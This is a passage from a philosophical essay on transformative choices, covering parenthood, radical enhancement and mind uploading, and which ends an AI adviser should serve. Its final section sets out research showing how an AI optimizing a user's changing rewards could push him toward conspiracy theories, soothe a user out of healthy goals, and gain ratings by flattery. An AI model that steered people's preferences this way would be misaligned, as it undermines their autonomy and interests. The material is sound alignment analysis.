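Chang also observes that big changes often leave a person's broadest ends alone, which an instrumentalist can use. An overworked city-dweller who moves to the country may become someone who sits on the porch watching the sunset, but she doesn't lose her morals. If Maya has ends she would keep whatever she did, her adviser could recommend the option that served them best.

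Suppose she has promised her father that he will never have to go into a care home, and her original ratings left this promise out. She thinks she has a 90% chance of keeping it if she stays childless, but only 50% if she has a child. If each of her selves values keeping it at 20 points on her own scale, parenthood gains 0.5 × 20 = 10 points in every row, and childlessness gains 0.9 × 20 = 18.

| Whose ratings | Parenthood | Childlessness |
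|---|---|---|
| Maya now | 14 | 24 |
| Maya as a parent | 19 | 20 |
| Maya after staying childless | 13 | 25 |

Instrumental advice works for the transformative choice here because all three selves now prefer childlessness. The adviser can recommend it without deciding how much weight each self should get or putting their ratings on a common scale, since he only compares numbers within each self's row.

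It works only because the parent values the promise enough. Leaving the promise aside, she prefers parenthood by 7 points. Staying childless makes Maya 40 percentage points more likely to keep the promise, so the parent must value keeping it at more than 7 ÷ 0.4 = 17.5 points to prefer childlessness. If she valued it at only 10, perhaps because she still believed in keeping promises but put her child first, she would rate parenthood 14 and childlessness 11, and the rows would conflict again. An end therefore has to keep enough of its importance relative to everything else, and parenthood is known for changing people's priorities.

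Avoiding suffering is another end that would probably survive. If a pregnancy were likely to leave Maya in severe pain for the rest of her life, this end could decide the matter for all three selves. Ordinarily, though, it is not enough to rank the options. Parents lose sleep and worry about their children, while childless people may be lonely or wish they had chosen differently. Maya may have no reason to expect more suffering from one life than from the other. How much she suffers will also depend on what she comes to care about, just as a parent is frightened when her child is ill because she loves the child.

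Some ends keep the same name after a transformative choice but change in content. Chang thinks that a general policy, such as looking out only for oneself and one's loved ones, can outlast such a choice. Maya could follow this policy all her life, but if she had a child, it would require new sacrifices for somebody who doesn't exist today. Flourishing is another of Chang's examples of a lasting end. Maya may now think that a flourishing life centres on her work, but as a parent she may think that it centres on her family. Broad ends are more likely to survive than specific ones, but partly because they leave so much open.

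Villiger describes Kauppinen's proposal that people should base such choices on something objectively valuable that builds on their past efforts and fits their commitments. An adviser who followed it would give Maya's career more weight than a vague wish to flourish. But judging what is objectively valuable goes beyond instrumental advice, and an adviser who looked only at her past efforts would tend to advise her against change.

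A higher-order preference might seem better suited to guiding the choice, since it is about which preferences to have. Wolfson mentions a person who goes into medicine to help people, is exposed to the wealth of the profession, and becomes a specialist who cares more about her income. Suppose she foresees this as a student and would rather not become such a person. She can treat avoiding it as an end like any other, and her adviser could suggest a job in a poor district where fewer of her colleagues are rich. If she would still hold this higher-order preference after becoming a wealthy specialist, her present and future selves agree about which preferences she should have. Both would then recommend the job in the poor district, even if the specialist had lost all enthusiasm for it.

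The specialist might instead be pleased to have got over her youthful earnestness. Her higher-order preference would then have changed along with her other preferences, as the boring father's did, and the student's preference wouldn't override the specialist's just because it was higher-order. Chang makes a related point that a person may have a general policy only because somebody brainwashed her.

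The instrumentalist can therefore guide some transformative choices, but not all. If no end that survives the change ranks the options, he would need a separate argument for relying on Maya's present preferences. He could instead accept that neither choice would be contrary to reason. Hume might have been comfortable with this, but Maya would still not know whether to have a child, even though she would know how to keep her promise to her father.

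## Enhancement and mind uploading as transformative choices, from 2011

Maya's promise to her father could settle her choice because she would still care about it as a parent. Technology may one day offer people changes that preserve fewer of their ends. Lyreskog and McKeown (2022), in *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, describe human enhancement as the use of medicine or technology to improve people's abilities, performance or well-being, rather than to restore them to normal. An enhancement might strengthen the body, sharpen the mind, or alter a person's emotions and moral feelings. It is radical if it takes someone far outside the human range, for example to an IQ of 500. Transhumanists want humanity to pursue such changes and hope these changes will eventually produce posthumans. *The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* (2024) defines posthumans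 as beings who would no longer be clearly human by today's standards.

In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) describes several ways of uploading a mind to a computer. Technicians might freeze a brain, slice it, record how the neurons in each layer connect, and run a model of the whole on a computer. This process would destroy the original brain. Alternatively, tiny robots might each learn to imitate one neuron and then replace it, until no neurons were left. A fine enough scan might copy a living brain without harming it.

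Nobody can do any of this yet. Weber's *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* (2025) still relies on imagined cases in which the technology works flawlessly. Brain-computer interfaces exist, and Lyreskog and McKeown cite a 2019 experiment that linked several people's brains so they could collaborate, but this technology is far from being able to replace a brain.

Anyone offered mind uploading would want to know whether she would survive it and what she would care about afterwards. She could be sure of surviving and still not know what she would care about.

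### A bet on survival

In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, Agar (2011) argues that uploading would almost always be irrational because it might be fatal. He is responding to Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who expects people to move into computers and become millions of times more intelligent. Kurzweil's plan works only if computers can be conscious, which the philosopher John Searle denies. Searle imagines himself in a room, following an English rule book that tells him which Chinese characters to write in response to the ones he receives. People outside think the room understands Chinese, but he doesn't understand a word. He thinks computers likewise manipulate symbols that mean nothing to them. If he is right, uploading would kill the person and leave a computer that talks and behaves like them.

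Agar calls the decision Searle's Wager, after Pascal's Wager. He assumes that uploading destroys the brain, and that people who stay biological can still have enhancements that leave the brain largely intact.

| | Computers can be conscious | Computers cannot be conscious |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay biological** | She lives, with modest enhancements | She lives, with modest enhancements |
| **Upload** | She lives, with far greater enhancements | She dies, and an unconscious machine replaces her |

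Agar also expects medicine to extend biological life enormously before anyone learns to upload. People offered the procedure would then have centuries to lose.

Agar wrote that the wager requires only a nonzero chance that Searle is right. Levy (2011), in *Searle's Wager*, objects that this principle would rule out too much, because many actions carry some chance of death. According to a summary on the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) website, Levy's examples include crossing the road and the brain implants that Agar seems to accept.

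In *On the irrationality of mind-uploading* (2012), Agar conceded that the probability matters but argued that it is high enough to make uploading irrational, according to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014). He reasoned that intelligent people who know all the arguments disagree about whether machines can think, so even confident believers should take seriously that they may be wrong. In his 2011 article, he had suggested that someone who is 80% sure that computers can think should still refuse to upload.

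Whether that is right depends on how much better the uploaded life would be. Suppose Maya rates death at 0 and a long, modestly enhanced biological life at 100. If she has an 80% chance of surviving the upload, uploading has the higher expected utility when she rates the uploaded life above 125, since 0.8 × 125 = 100. If she were dying and rated her remaining biological life at 5, a rating above 6.25 would be enough. Agar agrees that uploading could be rational for someone in that position.

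For everyone else, he has to explain why the uploaded life wouldn't be worth more than 125. He points out that most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although the expected payout is $100,000 in both cases, because the first million buys most of what they want. Similarly, modest enhancements would give people longer lives, better health and an easier time learning languages, and people have few desires that only uploading could satisfy.

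In another IEET summary, Levy answers that this depends on where a person starts. A multimillionaire may barely notice another £1 million but care a lot about £150 million, and people who had already enhanced themselves might feel the same about uploading. Levy accuses Agar of judging the benefits of uploading from our point of view and the risks from that of our long-lived descendants.

This complaint is fair, and it shows that the wager involves more than survival. Whether the uploaded life is worth 110 or 200 depends on whose ratings Maya uses. Agar may be right that we can't adopt the standpoint of a superintelligent being before we become one. But Maya couldn't adopt the parent's standpoint either, and she still had to decide how much the parent's rating of 9 should count.

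### Whether the upload would be Maya

Chalmers is more hopeful than Agar about survival. He asks what would happen to Maya's consciousness if chips that responded to signals exactly as her neurons did replaced those neurons one at a time. Her behaviour wouldn't change, so there are three possibilities:

1. Her consciousness disappears suddenly. Replacing some tiny component, perhaps a single neuron, would then have to make all the difference, which seems very unlikely.
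2. It fades gradually. At some point she might see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that colours looked as bright as ever, so she would be badly out of touch with her own experience.
3. It remains throughout.

Chalmers thinks the third is by far the most plausible, provided that computers can imitate neurons. Agar takes the second more seriously. He compares gradual replacement to Alzheimer's disease, except that the patient would still perform every task and so would never notice that her mind was shrinking. Chalmers gives a good reason to think this unlikely, but even a small chance of it might deter someone who expected to live another thousand years.

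Asking people who had already uploaded wouldn't settle the matter because, as Agar points out, an unconscious machine that perfectly imitated a person would also claim to be conscious. Chalmers predicts that most people will stop doubting once their friends and relatives have had part of their brains replaced and behave normally. He is probably right, but Agar could reply that people would be just as convinced even if those friends and relatives were no longer conscious.

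Even a conscious upload might not be the same person as the original. Chalmers imagines that a scan copies Dave without harming him, leaving a biological Dave and a digital one. It seems natural to say that the biological one is Dave and the other is a copy. But if the digital one isn't Dave in this case, it is hard to see how destroying the original brain would turn the copy into Dave.

Chalmers also gives an argument for the opposite conclusion. Suppose a chip replaces 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. He seems to survive each replacement, so he should survive all of them. The same process could take hours or seconds, and there seems to be no particular speed at which he would start to die. The limit is replacing the whole brain at once.

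These arguments can't both be sound. Chalmers leans towards the second. He would still hesitate before letting anyone destroy his brain, but he would happily upload gradually. Philosophers are divided about a similar case, in which a machine destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers that Chalmers cites, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31% towards the view that she dies.

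Weber defends the preference for gradual uploading against Wiley and Koene, who think that gradual replacement and copying either both preserve the person or both fail to. He replies that speed already matters for ordinary objects. If a garage replaces a car's worn parts over the years, the owner still has the same car, but if the mechanics threw away every part and built the same model from new ones, she would have a different car. Weber thinks this is because the earlier states of a gradually replaced object largely cause the later ones. He thinks the same could be true of people, so Maya could reasonably expect to survive gradual uploading but not copying.

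### Surviving with different ends

Suppose Maya knew she would survive uploading. It might not change her ends, at least initially. A perfect upload in Chalmers's sense would process everything as her brain did, so if Maya preferred staying biological just before uploading, the upload would presumably report the same preference. Uploading differs in this way from parenthood, where the new attachment is a normal part of the change.

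Her ends would be much less secure after that. Agar reports that Kurzweil compares brain signals, which travel at about 100 metres per second, with electronic signals, which travel at 300 million. Kurzweil expects uploaded minds to think at least thousands of times faster than we do and then keep improving. An upload might merge with other minds or live without a body. Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a complete redesign of her mind if it happened gradually, with reasonable psychological continuity from each stage to the next. But she might then want little of what she originally wanted.

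Agar suspects that most parents would be as horrified to learn that they will soon stop caring about their children's welfare as to learn that they will soon be unable to protect them. Radical enhancement might leave a parent able to protect her children but remove her desire to do so. She needn't regret this change, since regret would require some of the concern she had lost.

Levy thinks it can make sense to invest in something one doesn't yet value. A man in his early fifties who has no interest in bridge might learn it in case he enjoys it in retirement. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Agar replied that the man already wants a sociable retirement and sees bridge as part of one. The case then resembles Pettigrew's ice cream order, in which a stable end explains why someone should plan for a different taste. An upload who had become part of a collective mind might not want a sociable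 retirement or anything else the man is planning for.

In his 2014 book *Truly Human Enhancement*, Agar goes further and argues that radical enhancement is a loss by human standards. As Lyreskog and McKeown summarise him, the further an experience lies outside the normal human range, the less we can engage with it and the less it is worth to us. The new life might be good for the enhanced being without being good for a human. Someone who could no longer follow ordinary human life would also have given up something worthwhile.

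Lyreskog and McKeown reply that people have different values, and that someone might care more about stepping into the unknown than about anything on Agar's list. Measuring the new life by the old person's ability to engage with it is also a problem. A six-year-old can't engage with most of what adults care about, but that doesn't make growing up a loss. Agar could answer that growing up is part of a human life and becoming posthuman isn't. That is true, but it assumes that Maya should keep using human standards after she stops being human, which is what she is trying to decide. His argument amounts to preferring her present ratings, except that it also implies that someone who longed to be posthuman would be mistaken.

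### Enough information to choose

Lyreskog and McKeown don't claim that radical enhancement would be bad. They argue that in some cases nobody could rationally choose it, because nobody could know enough about it beforehand. Their argument has three premises:

1. A choice is rational only if the person considers enough substantial information about it.
2. By definition, a person can't get enough of that information about a transformative experience before choosing it.
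3. Some human enhancements are, or would lead to, transformative experiences.

They conclude that it can be impossible in principle to choose some enhancements rationally, by which they mean maximising expected utility.

They illustrate the first premise with a game show. A contestant has to choose between two boxes and knows that one holds much more money. One is orange and fluffy and makes a vague noise, while the other is purple and shiny and makes a loud one. None of this information helps her choose. If the host tells her that purple boxes always hold the bigger prize, she should take the purple one.

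For the second premise, they contrast learning to swim with going into space. Someone who has never swum can watch swimmers and ask them about it, and swimming rarely changes who a person is. But astronauts who see the Earth from space often report the Overview Effect, a sense of connection to humanity and the planet. The experience still seems to transform people even though earlier astronauts have described it. It doesn't always make them happier. After walking on the Moon, Buzz Aldrin felt that no project was worth devoting himself to, and he struggled with alcoholism for years.

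The first people to have a radical enhancement would know even less about what to expect than today's astronauts. Like the first astronauts in the 1960s, they would have no testimony to rely on, since nobody has yet had an IQ of 500. To support the third premise, Lyreskog and McKeown cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asks us to imagine a mind as far above ours as ours is above a beetle's. They also quote a person diagnosed with psychopathy who reported feeling emotions at zero to two out of ten when most people feel them at seven or eight. Gaining an ordinary moral sense might open up a new dimension of experience for some people, and extending everybody's empathy to all of humanity might change the rest of us by a similar amount.

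The third premise is plausible, but the other two seem to use "enough information" in different senses. The first is convincing if the phrase means enough to compare the options. The second is true by definition only if it means enough to know what the experience will be like and how one will feel about it. Someone can have enough information in the first sense but not the second, as at the Mystery Closet. A dying woman may have no idea what it is like to be an upload but still have good reason to prefer a chance of becoming one to certain death.

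Even in the game show, lack of information doesn't make it irrational to take a box. The contestant has no reason to prefer either one, but she would be foolish to go home without picking one. The premises therefore show at most that she has no way to tell which option she should choose.

People can also refuse some transformative experiences without difficulty. *Transformative experiences, rational decisions and shark attacks* (2024) argues that such experiences create a problem for rational choice only when they could satisfy some of a person's new core preferences and frustrate others. It adds that people can partly imagine what a traumatic one would be like. On this view, a person can rationally decide against a shark attack without having survived one. Uploading would be a difficult case if the upload loved thinking at great speed but missed the company of slower people.

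Lyreskog and McKeown's conclusion may still be true of the first person offered an IQ of 500. She might have so little evidence about the result that she couldn't give it even a rough value. But this doesn't follow from the definition of a transformative experience, so it would have to be shown for each enhancement.

Sato and Ota (2024) review the debate about the wager and the more recent one about transformation, and briefly argue that a rational choice to upload remains possible even if uploading inevitably involves a transformative experience. Lyreskog and McKeown could accept this for some people. They allow that it may be rational to enhance oneself to explore new states of mind, to change for the sake of changing, or to join a group whose members have already changed. They object that advocates of enhancement seldom give these reasons and instead promise a better life. An adviser could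 help someone who only wanted to find out what being an upload was like, but would have much less basis for advising someone who wanted to be happier.

### Refusing while the world changes

Lyreskog and McKeown argue in a footnote that Maya can rationally refuse uploading even if she knows too little about the uploaded life to choose it, because she is familiar with her present life and knows how she values it. They admit that someone might object that comparing two options requires knowing both, but think the objection would need further argument.

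Refusing doesn't guarantee that her present life will continue. Chalmers describes his own choice as one between uploading and "continuing in an increasingly slow biological embodiment", and wonders whether people like him would have a place in a world of artificial intelligence. Agar doubts that uploads and unenhanced people could maintain a stable social arrangement if the uploads' power grew ever faster. He contrasts this with the optimism of James Hughes, a transhumanist who thinks democracies could treat all persons equally however much they had enhanced themselves. If Hughes is wrong, the unenhanced could end up in a society that no one has lived in before.

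Her personal life might change too, even if she stayed biological. In Paul's vampire story, all of your friends have already been bitten. Similarly, if Maya's friends and relatives uploaded and began to think a thousand times faster than she did, she would lose most of her conversations. Her rating for staying biological is based on a life in which those people are still around, so it could be as poor a guide as her rating for uploading.

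Lyreskog and McKeown's point does hold for her values. If she refuses, she will probably face the unfamiliar world with roughly the values she has now, and can use them to judge what happens. That gives her some reason to refuse, but only if she already gives those values priority.

A better argument for refusing at first is that a person who refuses may be able to accept later, once others can tell her how uploading went, but she can't reverse the choice in the same way after her brain is destroyed. She risks little by waiting if she is healthy and the offer remains open, and much more if she is ill. Not everyone can wait, however, because someone has to go first for others to learn from the result.

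Lyreskog and McKeown don't want to ban transformative enhancements. They point out that people are allowed to become parents or fly to the Moon without being able to know what it will be like, and they see no reason to treat enhancement differently unless it would cause other substantial harms. The mistreatment of unenhanced people, which Agar worries about, could be such a harm, though it has nothing to do with whether choosing enhancement is rational.

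They propose that people who want to transform themselves should decide together with a larger network of others, instead of facing a ban. They mention support groups for prospective parents and systems that help people with dementia make decisions with their carers. Deciding together could slow down a rash decision and bring in evidence the person had missed. But a network of unenhanced people would know as little as she did, and enhanced members would be judging by their new values. If the two groups disagreed, the conflict between her own selves would recur as a conflict between them.

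### Three choices compared

The differences between parenthood, radical enhancement and uploading affect how much an adviser can do:

| | Can it be reversed? | Who can testify? | How large is the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Parenthood** | No, once the child exists | A great many parents | New attachments and priorities, but the same human faculties |
| **Radical enhancement** | Possibly, depending on the method | Nobody at first | New faculties, and perhaps new ends |
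| **Uploading** | No, if it destroys the brain | Nobody at first, and later only uploads, whose consciousness others may doubt | Perhaps none initially, but with no obvious limit afterwards |

Enhancement may be less reversible than the first column suggests. Even if surgeons could undo the procedure, the enhanced person would have to ask them to. The father in Ullmann-Margalit's example liked being boring once he had become so, and somebody with an IQ of 500 might regard her old mind much as we regard a beetle's. The change could then be permanent in practice because nobody who had been through it wanted to go back.

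A method that copied the brain without harming it would leave the original Maya in place, but it might not avoid this. If the upload was only a copy, Maya would have created somebody else with her memories, without being transformed herself. Chalmers mentions another possibility, based on Parfit's work, that she would survive as both. Both later sets of ratings would then exist at the same time. An adviser could ask each Maya how she was getting on, but Maya would still have needed a way of weighing the two sets of ratings before she agreed to the scan.

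Testimony would improve as more people went ahead. A thousand enhanced people could say whether they slept well and whether their marriages had lasted, and an adviser could check some of this without sharing their values. With uploads, he would also have to consider that those giving cheerful reports might not be conscious. Parenthood is the easiest of the three choices to study, but Maya still couldn't determine from the evidence which of her ratings to use.

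### Small steps

Making a large change in small steps seems safer. If Chalmers and Weber are right, it improves a person's chances of surviving an upload. It would also give her evidence about herself. After a modest memory implant, Maya would know how it felt and could judge the next one better than somebody who had never had one. Some steps might be reversible. Agar imagines neuroscientists removing the part of a brain that does multiplication and preserving it so that they can put it back after testing an implant.

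Small steps do much less to protect Maya's ends. Chalmers's argument for gradual survival works because identity carries over from one stage to the next. If Dave is the same person after one month, and that person is the same after two, then Dave is the same person after two. Approval doesn't carry over. Maya could be happy to become the person she would be after the first implant, and that person could be happy to have the second, and so on up to the hundredth, even though Maya would be appalled by the result.

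Suppose she rates the company of her friends at 10, and each implant would lower that rating by 1 but make her own thoughts more absorbing. She would accept losing 1 point at any stage, but never 5 at once. After ten implants she doesn't care about her friends at all, and she has approved every step. Pettigrew's suggestion that people should give more weight to selves who resemble them wouldn't prevent this, because each step leads to a self very similar to the one before.

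Agar's standard has the same weakness. On his account, someone loses little from an enhancement that takes her slightly outside the normal range. If enough people have it, the normal range moves, and the next enhancement is again only slightly outside it.

Whether this is drifting depends on what Maya has in mind when she starts. If she considers only the next implant, she is drifting in Ullmann-Margalit's sense, however carefully her adviser researches each operation. If she considers where the whole series is likely to lead and goes ahead anyway, she is opting, but over years. Her old and new ends may then conflict as much as they would after a single operation. She might also be aspiring to something she half understands, such as a deeper appreciation of mathematics, and be ready to stop if the implants were not leading her towards it.

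She could write down her present ratings and compare them with her new ones after each step, which would at least reveal a change she might otherwise miss. She could also resolve to stop once the Maya who wrote the list would no longer agree to continue. But like Parfit's young Russian, she would then be giving her earlier self a veto, and if she had come to love her fiftieth implant, she might reasonably ask why that veto should bind her.

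## Which ends an AI adviser should serve when the person will change

Parfit's young Russian relied on his wife to hold him to his ideals, and people could ask an AI assistant to do the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes Alice, who is worried about her health and tells her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. Both instructions come from Alice, and the assistant can't obey both.

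Maya's adviser faces this problem over her whole life. Suppose the adviser is an AI that can predict how each option would go and how it would change her, so every number in her original table is right and on the same scale. The AI could serve her present ends, the ends she will have, or a combination of the two. It could also serve what she would want if fully informed, give her the facts without a recommendation, or help her form her ends.

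### Her present ends

An adviser that serves Maya's present ends recommends not having a child, by 6 to 4. This policy leaves her in charge and seems to give the AI no incentive to change her, since it wouldn't count any new ends she acquired.

An assistant that serves a person's original ends can still change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His assistant can motivate him to become one, but once he lives as a poet he will hate it. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes. His ends change because living as a poet fulfills his ambition but also makes him lose it.

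The policy can also stop people from changing when they should. If a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants while he still approves of his unhealthy habits of thought, it may encourage those habits even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking him again every few months may not help, because the chatbot will have been encouraging him to give the same answer.

Maya may not even have a 6 and a 4 for the adviser to find. The cognitive scientists John McCoy and Tomer Ullman doubt that people have settled preferences to consult about such choices. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form their preferences when asked about them. For example, people like a medical treatment better when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the odds are the same. Choosing something can also make people value it more,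 mostly when their preferences were already weak or uncertain.

Maya might therefore give different ratings depending on whether the adviser asked what she would miss about her freedom or what she would miss about having a family. She may still have some settled ends. The wording of the question might change a 6 to 4 lead in her ratings, but it probably wouldn't change her commitment to the promise she made her father.

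### The ends she will have

If the adviser counts only Maya's later ratings, it recommends having the child, by 9 to 7. This seems fair because each life is rated by the person who would live it. But an adviser that talks to Maya every day can change her later ratings as well as predict them.

Suppose that a few months of conversation could leave her wanting little besides an undemanding job and evenings in front of the television. These numbers are invented too:

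| Life | Maya now | Maya once she is living it |
|---|---|---|
| Parenthood | 4 | 9 |
| Childlessness | 6 | 7 |
| Easy job and television | 2 | 10 |

The adviser should now steer her towards television. It wouldn't have to lie to her, and she would thank it afterwards. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case, in which Alice's assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, so it helps her stop worrying. She ends up content with her unhealthy diet, though that outcome would have horrified her at the start.

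A ban on deception wouldn't be enough, since people can talk themselves and each other out of their ambitions without deceiving anyone. The adviser also couldn't ignore every later rating that came from a change in Maya's ends, because the parent's 9 comes from one too. To treat parenthood and television differently, the adviser needs some view about which changes are acceptable, and it can't get that view from the later ratings.

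### A mixture of both

Pettigrew's weighted sum gives Maya's present self some protection, but how much depends on the weights. If her present self has a weight of 0.3, television scores 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.6, just ahead of parenthood at 7.5 and well ahead of childlessness at 6.7. If her present self has a weight of 0.8, television scores only 3.6 and childlessness wins with 6.2. Television would then win only if the adviser could make her future self rate it above 23, which is impossible on a scale that stops at 10, but the theory doesn't specify a maximum.

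Maya could also cheat. Carroll and colleagues point out that selves with conflicting preferences have a reason to vote strategically. If Maya knows that her present self has a weight of only 0.3, she can rate parenthood 1 instead of her honest 4. Parenthood then scores 6.6 and loses to childlessness, which scores 6.7. Her future self as a parent would have the same reason to exaggerate, but she doesn't exist yet. An AI that had to ask Maya for her ratings would face this problem, unlike one that could read her real ratings directly.

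### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues give a mathematical model of an adviser that can change the person it serves. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard way of describing an AI that acts over time. At each step the world is in some state, the AI takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function scores what happened. The AI looks for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest total reward on average. Usually one fixed reward function represents what the user wants. In their version, the person's reward function can change along with the world:

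$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Here *s* is the state of the world, *a* is the AI's action, and *θ* is the person's cognitive state, which determines how she scores things. The expression gives the probability of each new world state and cognitive state, given the previous ones and the AI's action. *θ* covers beliefs and moods as well as values, because current methods of learning what people want can't separate them.

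Carroll and colleagues call a case "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Maya's original table is ambiguous in this sense, but the version with her promise to her father isn't, because childlessness was the best option in all three rows.

Their smallest example is Bob, whose AI can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and if it does nothing, he is his natural self. He scores the two actions as follows:

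| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy-theorist Bob | −100 | 100 |

Bob starts as his natural self. Suppose the AI adds up the scores he gives at each step. If it leaves him alone for *H* steps, the total is 10*H*. If it shows him conspiracy theories every time, the score is −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, for a total of 100*H* − 200. Leaving him alone gives the higher total over two steps (20 versus 0), but showing him conspiracy theories gives the higher total over three (100 versus 30), and the gap widens with each further step.

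Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change. If the person's average score per step would be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, the AI will do best by causing the change, as long as it plans far enough ahead. An adviser planning for the rest of Maya's life would be looking very far ahead. Making it short-sighted wouldn't reliably solve the problem, because clickbait attracts clicks immediately and loses the reader's trust only later.

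They compare eight notions of alignment, which differ mainly in whose scores count:

| Notion | Whose scores count | What happens to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Conspiracy theories, given at least three steps |
| Final reward | The person at the end, judging everything | Conspiracy theories, even with one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start, judging everything | Left alone, but kept a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one |
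| Natural shifts reward | The person as he would have been without the AI | Left alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI mustn't alter how he changes | Left alone |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Left alone, but kept a conspiracy theorist if he is one |
| Privileged reward | Whichever version of him the designers think is right | Depends on the designers |
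| ParetoUD | Every version he could become | Left alone |

ParetoUD requires a policy that every possible version of the person finds at least as good as the AI doing nothing. Among those policies, it picks one that can't be made better for one version without making it worse for another.

According to Carroll and colleagues, the usual way of training chatbots comes close to optimizing final reward. People rate an answer after reading it, so a chatbot can get higher ratings by flattering or misleading them.

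Leaving Bob alone seems right, and several of the notions support it. But Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who has exactly the same scores as Bob. When she is tired and scrolling on her phone, she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has energy, she is glad of the nudges and wants them even for times when she is tired. Many people would want the trainer to nudge her, though some would find that paternalistic. Anyone who thinks an AI should nudge Diana but leave Bob alone must be relying on something other than the scores. Maya's adviser faces a similar problem, because Maya rates both parenthood and television low now and high later.

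Carroll and colleagues argue that designers who treat Maya's preferences as one more fact about the world, like the weather, and use a single reward function that takes them into account must still decide which preferences to use when scoring a step during which her preferences change. If Maya has a child between one step and the next, the designers could score the birth by the preferences she had before it or by those she has afterward.

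Natural shifts reward gives an odd result in Maya's case. Suppose that without the adviser she would certainly have stayed childless. The childless Maya then judges both lives, and she prefers childlessness by 7 to 3. If she would certainly have had the child, the parent does the judging and prefers parenthood by 9 to 2. In both cases the adviser recommends what she would have done anyway. If she had a 50% chance of having the child, parenthood averages 6 and childlessness 4.5, and parenthood stays ahead as long as that chance is above about 36%. But the chance that she would have had a child without advice isn't much of a reason to have one.

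ParetoUD is safer but less useful. If Maya would stay childless without advice, the adviser can't recommend having a child, because both her present self and her childless future self would object. If she would have a child without advice, the adviser can't persuade her not to, because her future self as a parent would object.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight notions either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical, and that there may be no definitive answer to what is best for a person whose preferences change. Their examples are tiny and use numbers they chose, so they don't show how often real assistants would go wrong. But they assumed that the AI knew all of a person's possible reward functions and how these would change, so better prediction wouldn't remove the difficulty. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each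 other acceptably without such a theory.

### What she would want if fully informed

Full-information theories hold that what is good for a person is what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts and thought about them clearly. In a common version, the informed person considers what she would want her ordinary self to do. Carroll and colleagues mention two related ideas. Roderick Firth's 1952 ideal observer knows everything and can imagine it all vividly. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that AI should follow what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were.

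An adviser that followed such a theory would recommend whatever a fully informed Maya would want for the actual Maya. This seems to offer a standpoint from which to compare a person's verdicts before and after the change, which Ullmann-Margalit thought was missing. It also builds on what instrumental advisers already do when they correct someone who has mistaken petrol for gin.

David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) object that no single standpoint can take in all the lives to be compared. To know what parenthood would be like for her, the informed Maya would need to have felt a parent's love for her child. She would also need to know what childlessness would be like, including how it feels to be absorbed in her work without ever having felt that love. She can't know both lives as she would live them, because somebody who remembers loving a child doesn't experience childlessness as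 the childless Maya would.

If she lived one life after the other, the first would affect how the second felt. If she forgot the first before starting the second, she would have nothing to compare the second with. She could instead read perfect reports of both, but if Paul is right, reports can't convey what parenthood is like.

The adviser might answer that accurate ratings are enough, as they were for the Mystery Closet. Then the informed Maya has the same table as before and still has to choose which row to use. She will probably choose childlessness if she keeps her present values, and parenthood if learning about it gives her a parent's attachments, though in that case the information has changed her ends. An adviser could therefore get either answer by choosing how to inform her.

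People can disagree even about the conditions for being well informed. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that requirements such as calm reflection and plenty of time are themselves preferences about which preferences to trust. Some people feel that their true wishes emerge when they are emotional. An adviser that always waited for Maya to calm down would be assuming that her calm preferences are the ones to trust.

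### Facts without a recommendation

The adviser could instead show Maya the whole table and explain how it arrived at the numbers, without recommending an option. This respects her right to decide and avoids claiming an authority that none of the other policies can justify. It leaves her original question unanswered, but that may be better than an answer that depends on a hidden choice between her selves.

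However, it is hard to inform someone without influencing her, because the adviser has to mention something first. Sunstein has argued that some framing of people's choices is inevitable, so it makes no sense to object to framing in general. Koralus (2025) replies in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* that this is exaggerated. Psychologists have to work hard to find wordings that reliably change people's choices, and switching between equivalent wordings often makes hardly any difference. Some of the known effects also shrink as people gain experience.

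Koralus is probably right about many everyday choices. But Maya has no experience of deciding whether to have a first child, and an AI that can predict her reactions can find the wording that would sway her. If it predicted that she would have the child after hearing about sleepless nights first and grandchildren last, but not after hearing them in reverse order, it would hardly be leaving the decision to her. It could choose the order at random or answer only what she asked. Either would prevent deliberate steering, though her choice might still depend on the order.

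An adviser can also narrow the options without ranking those that remain. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes two ways for an AI to pursue several objectives. It can give each objective a weight and pick the option with the highest total. Or it can discard every option for which another is better on at least one objective and at least as good on the rest, then list what remains. Researchers used the second method to compare hundreds of policies for sharing donated livers across the United States, and left the final choice to policymakers. If the objectives are to satisfy each row of Maya's table, both parenthood and childlessness stay on the list.

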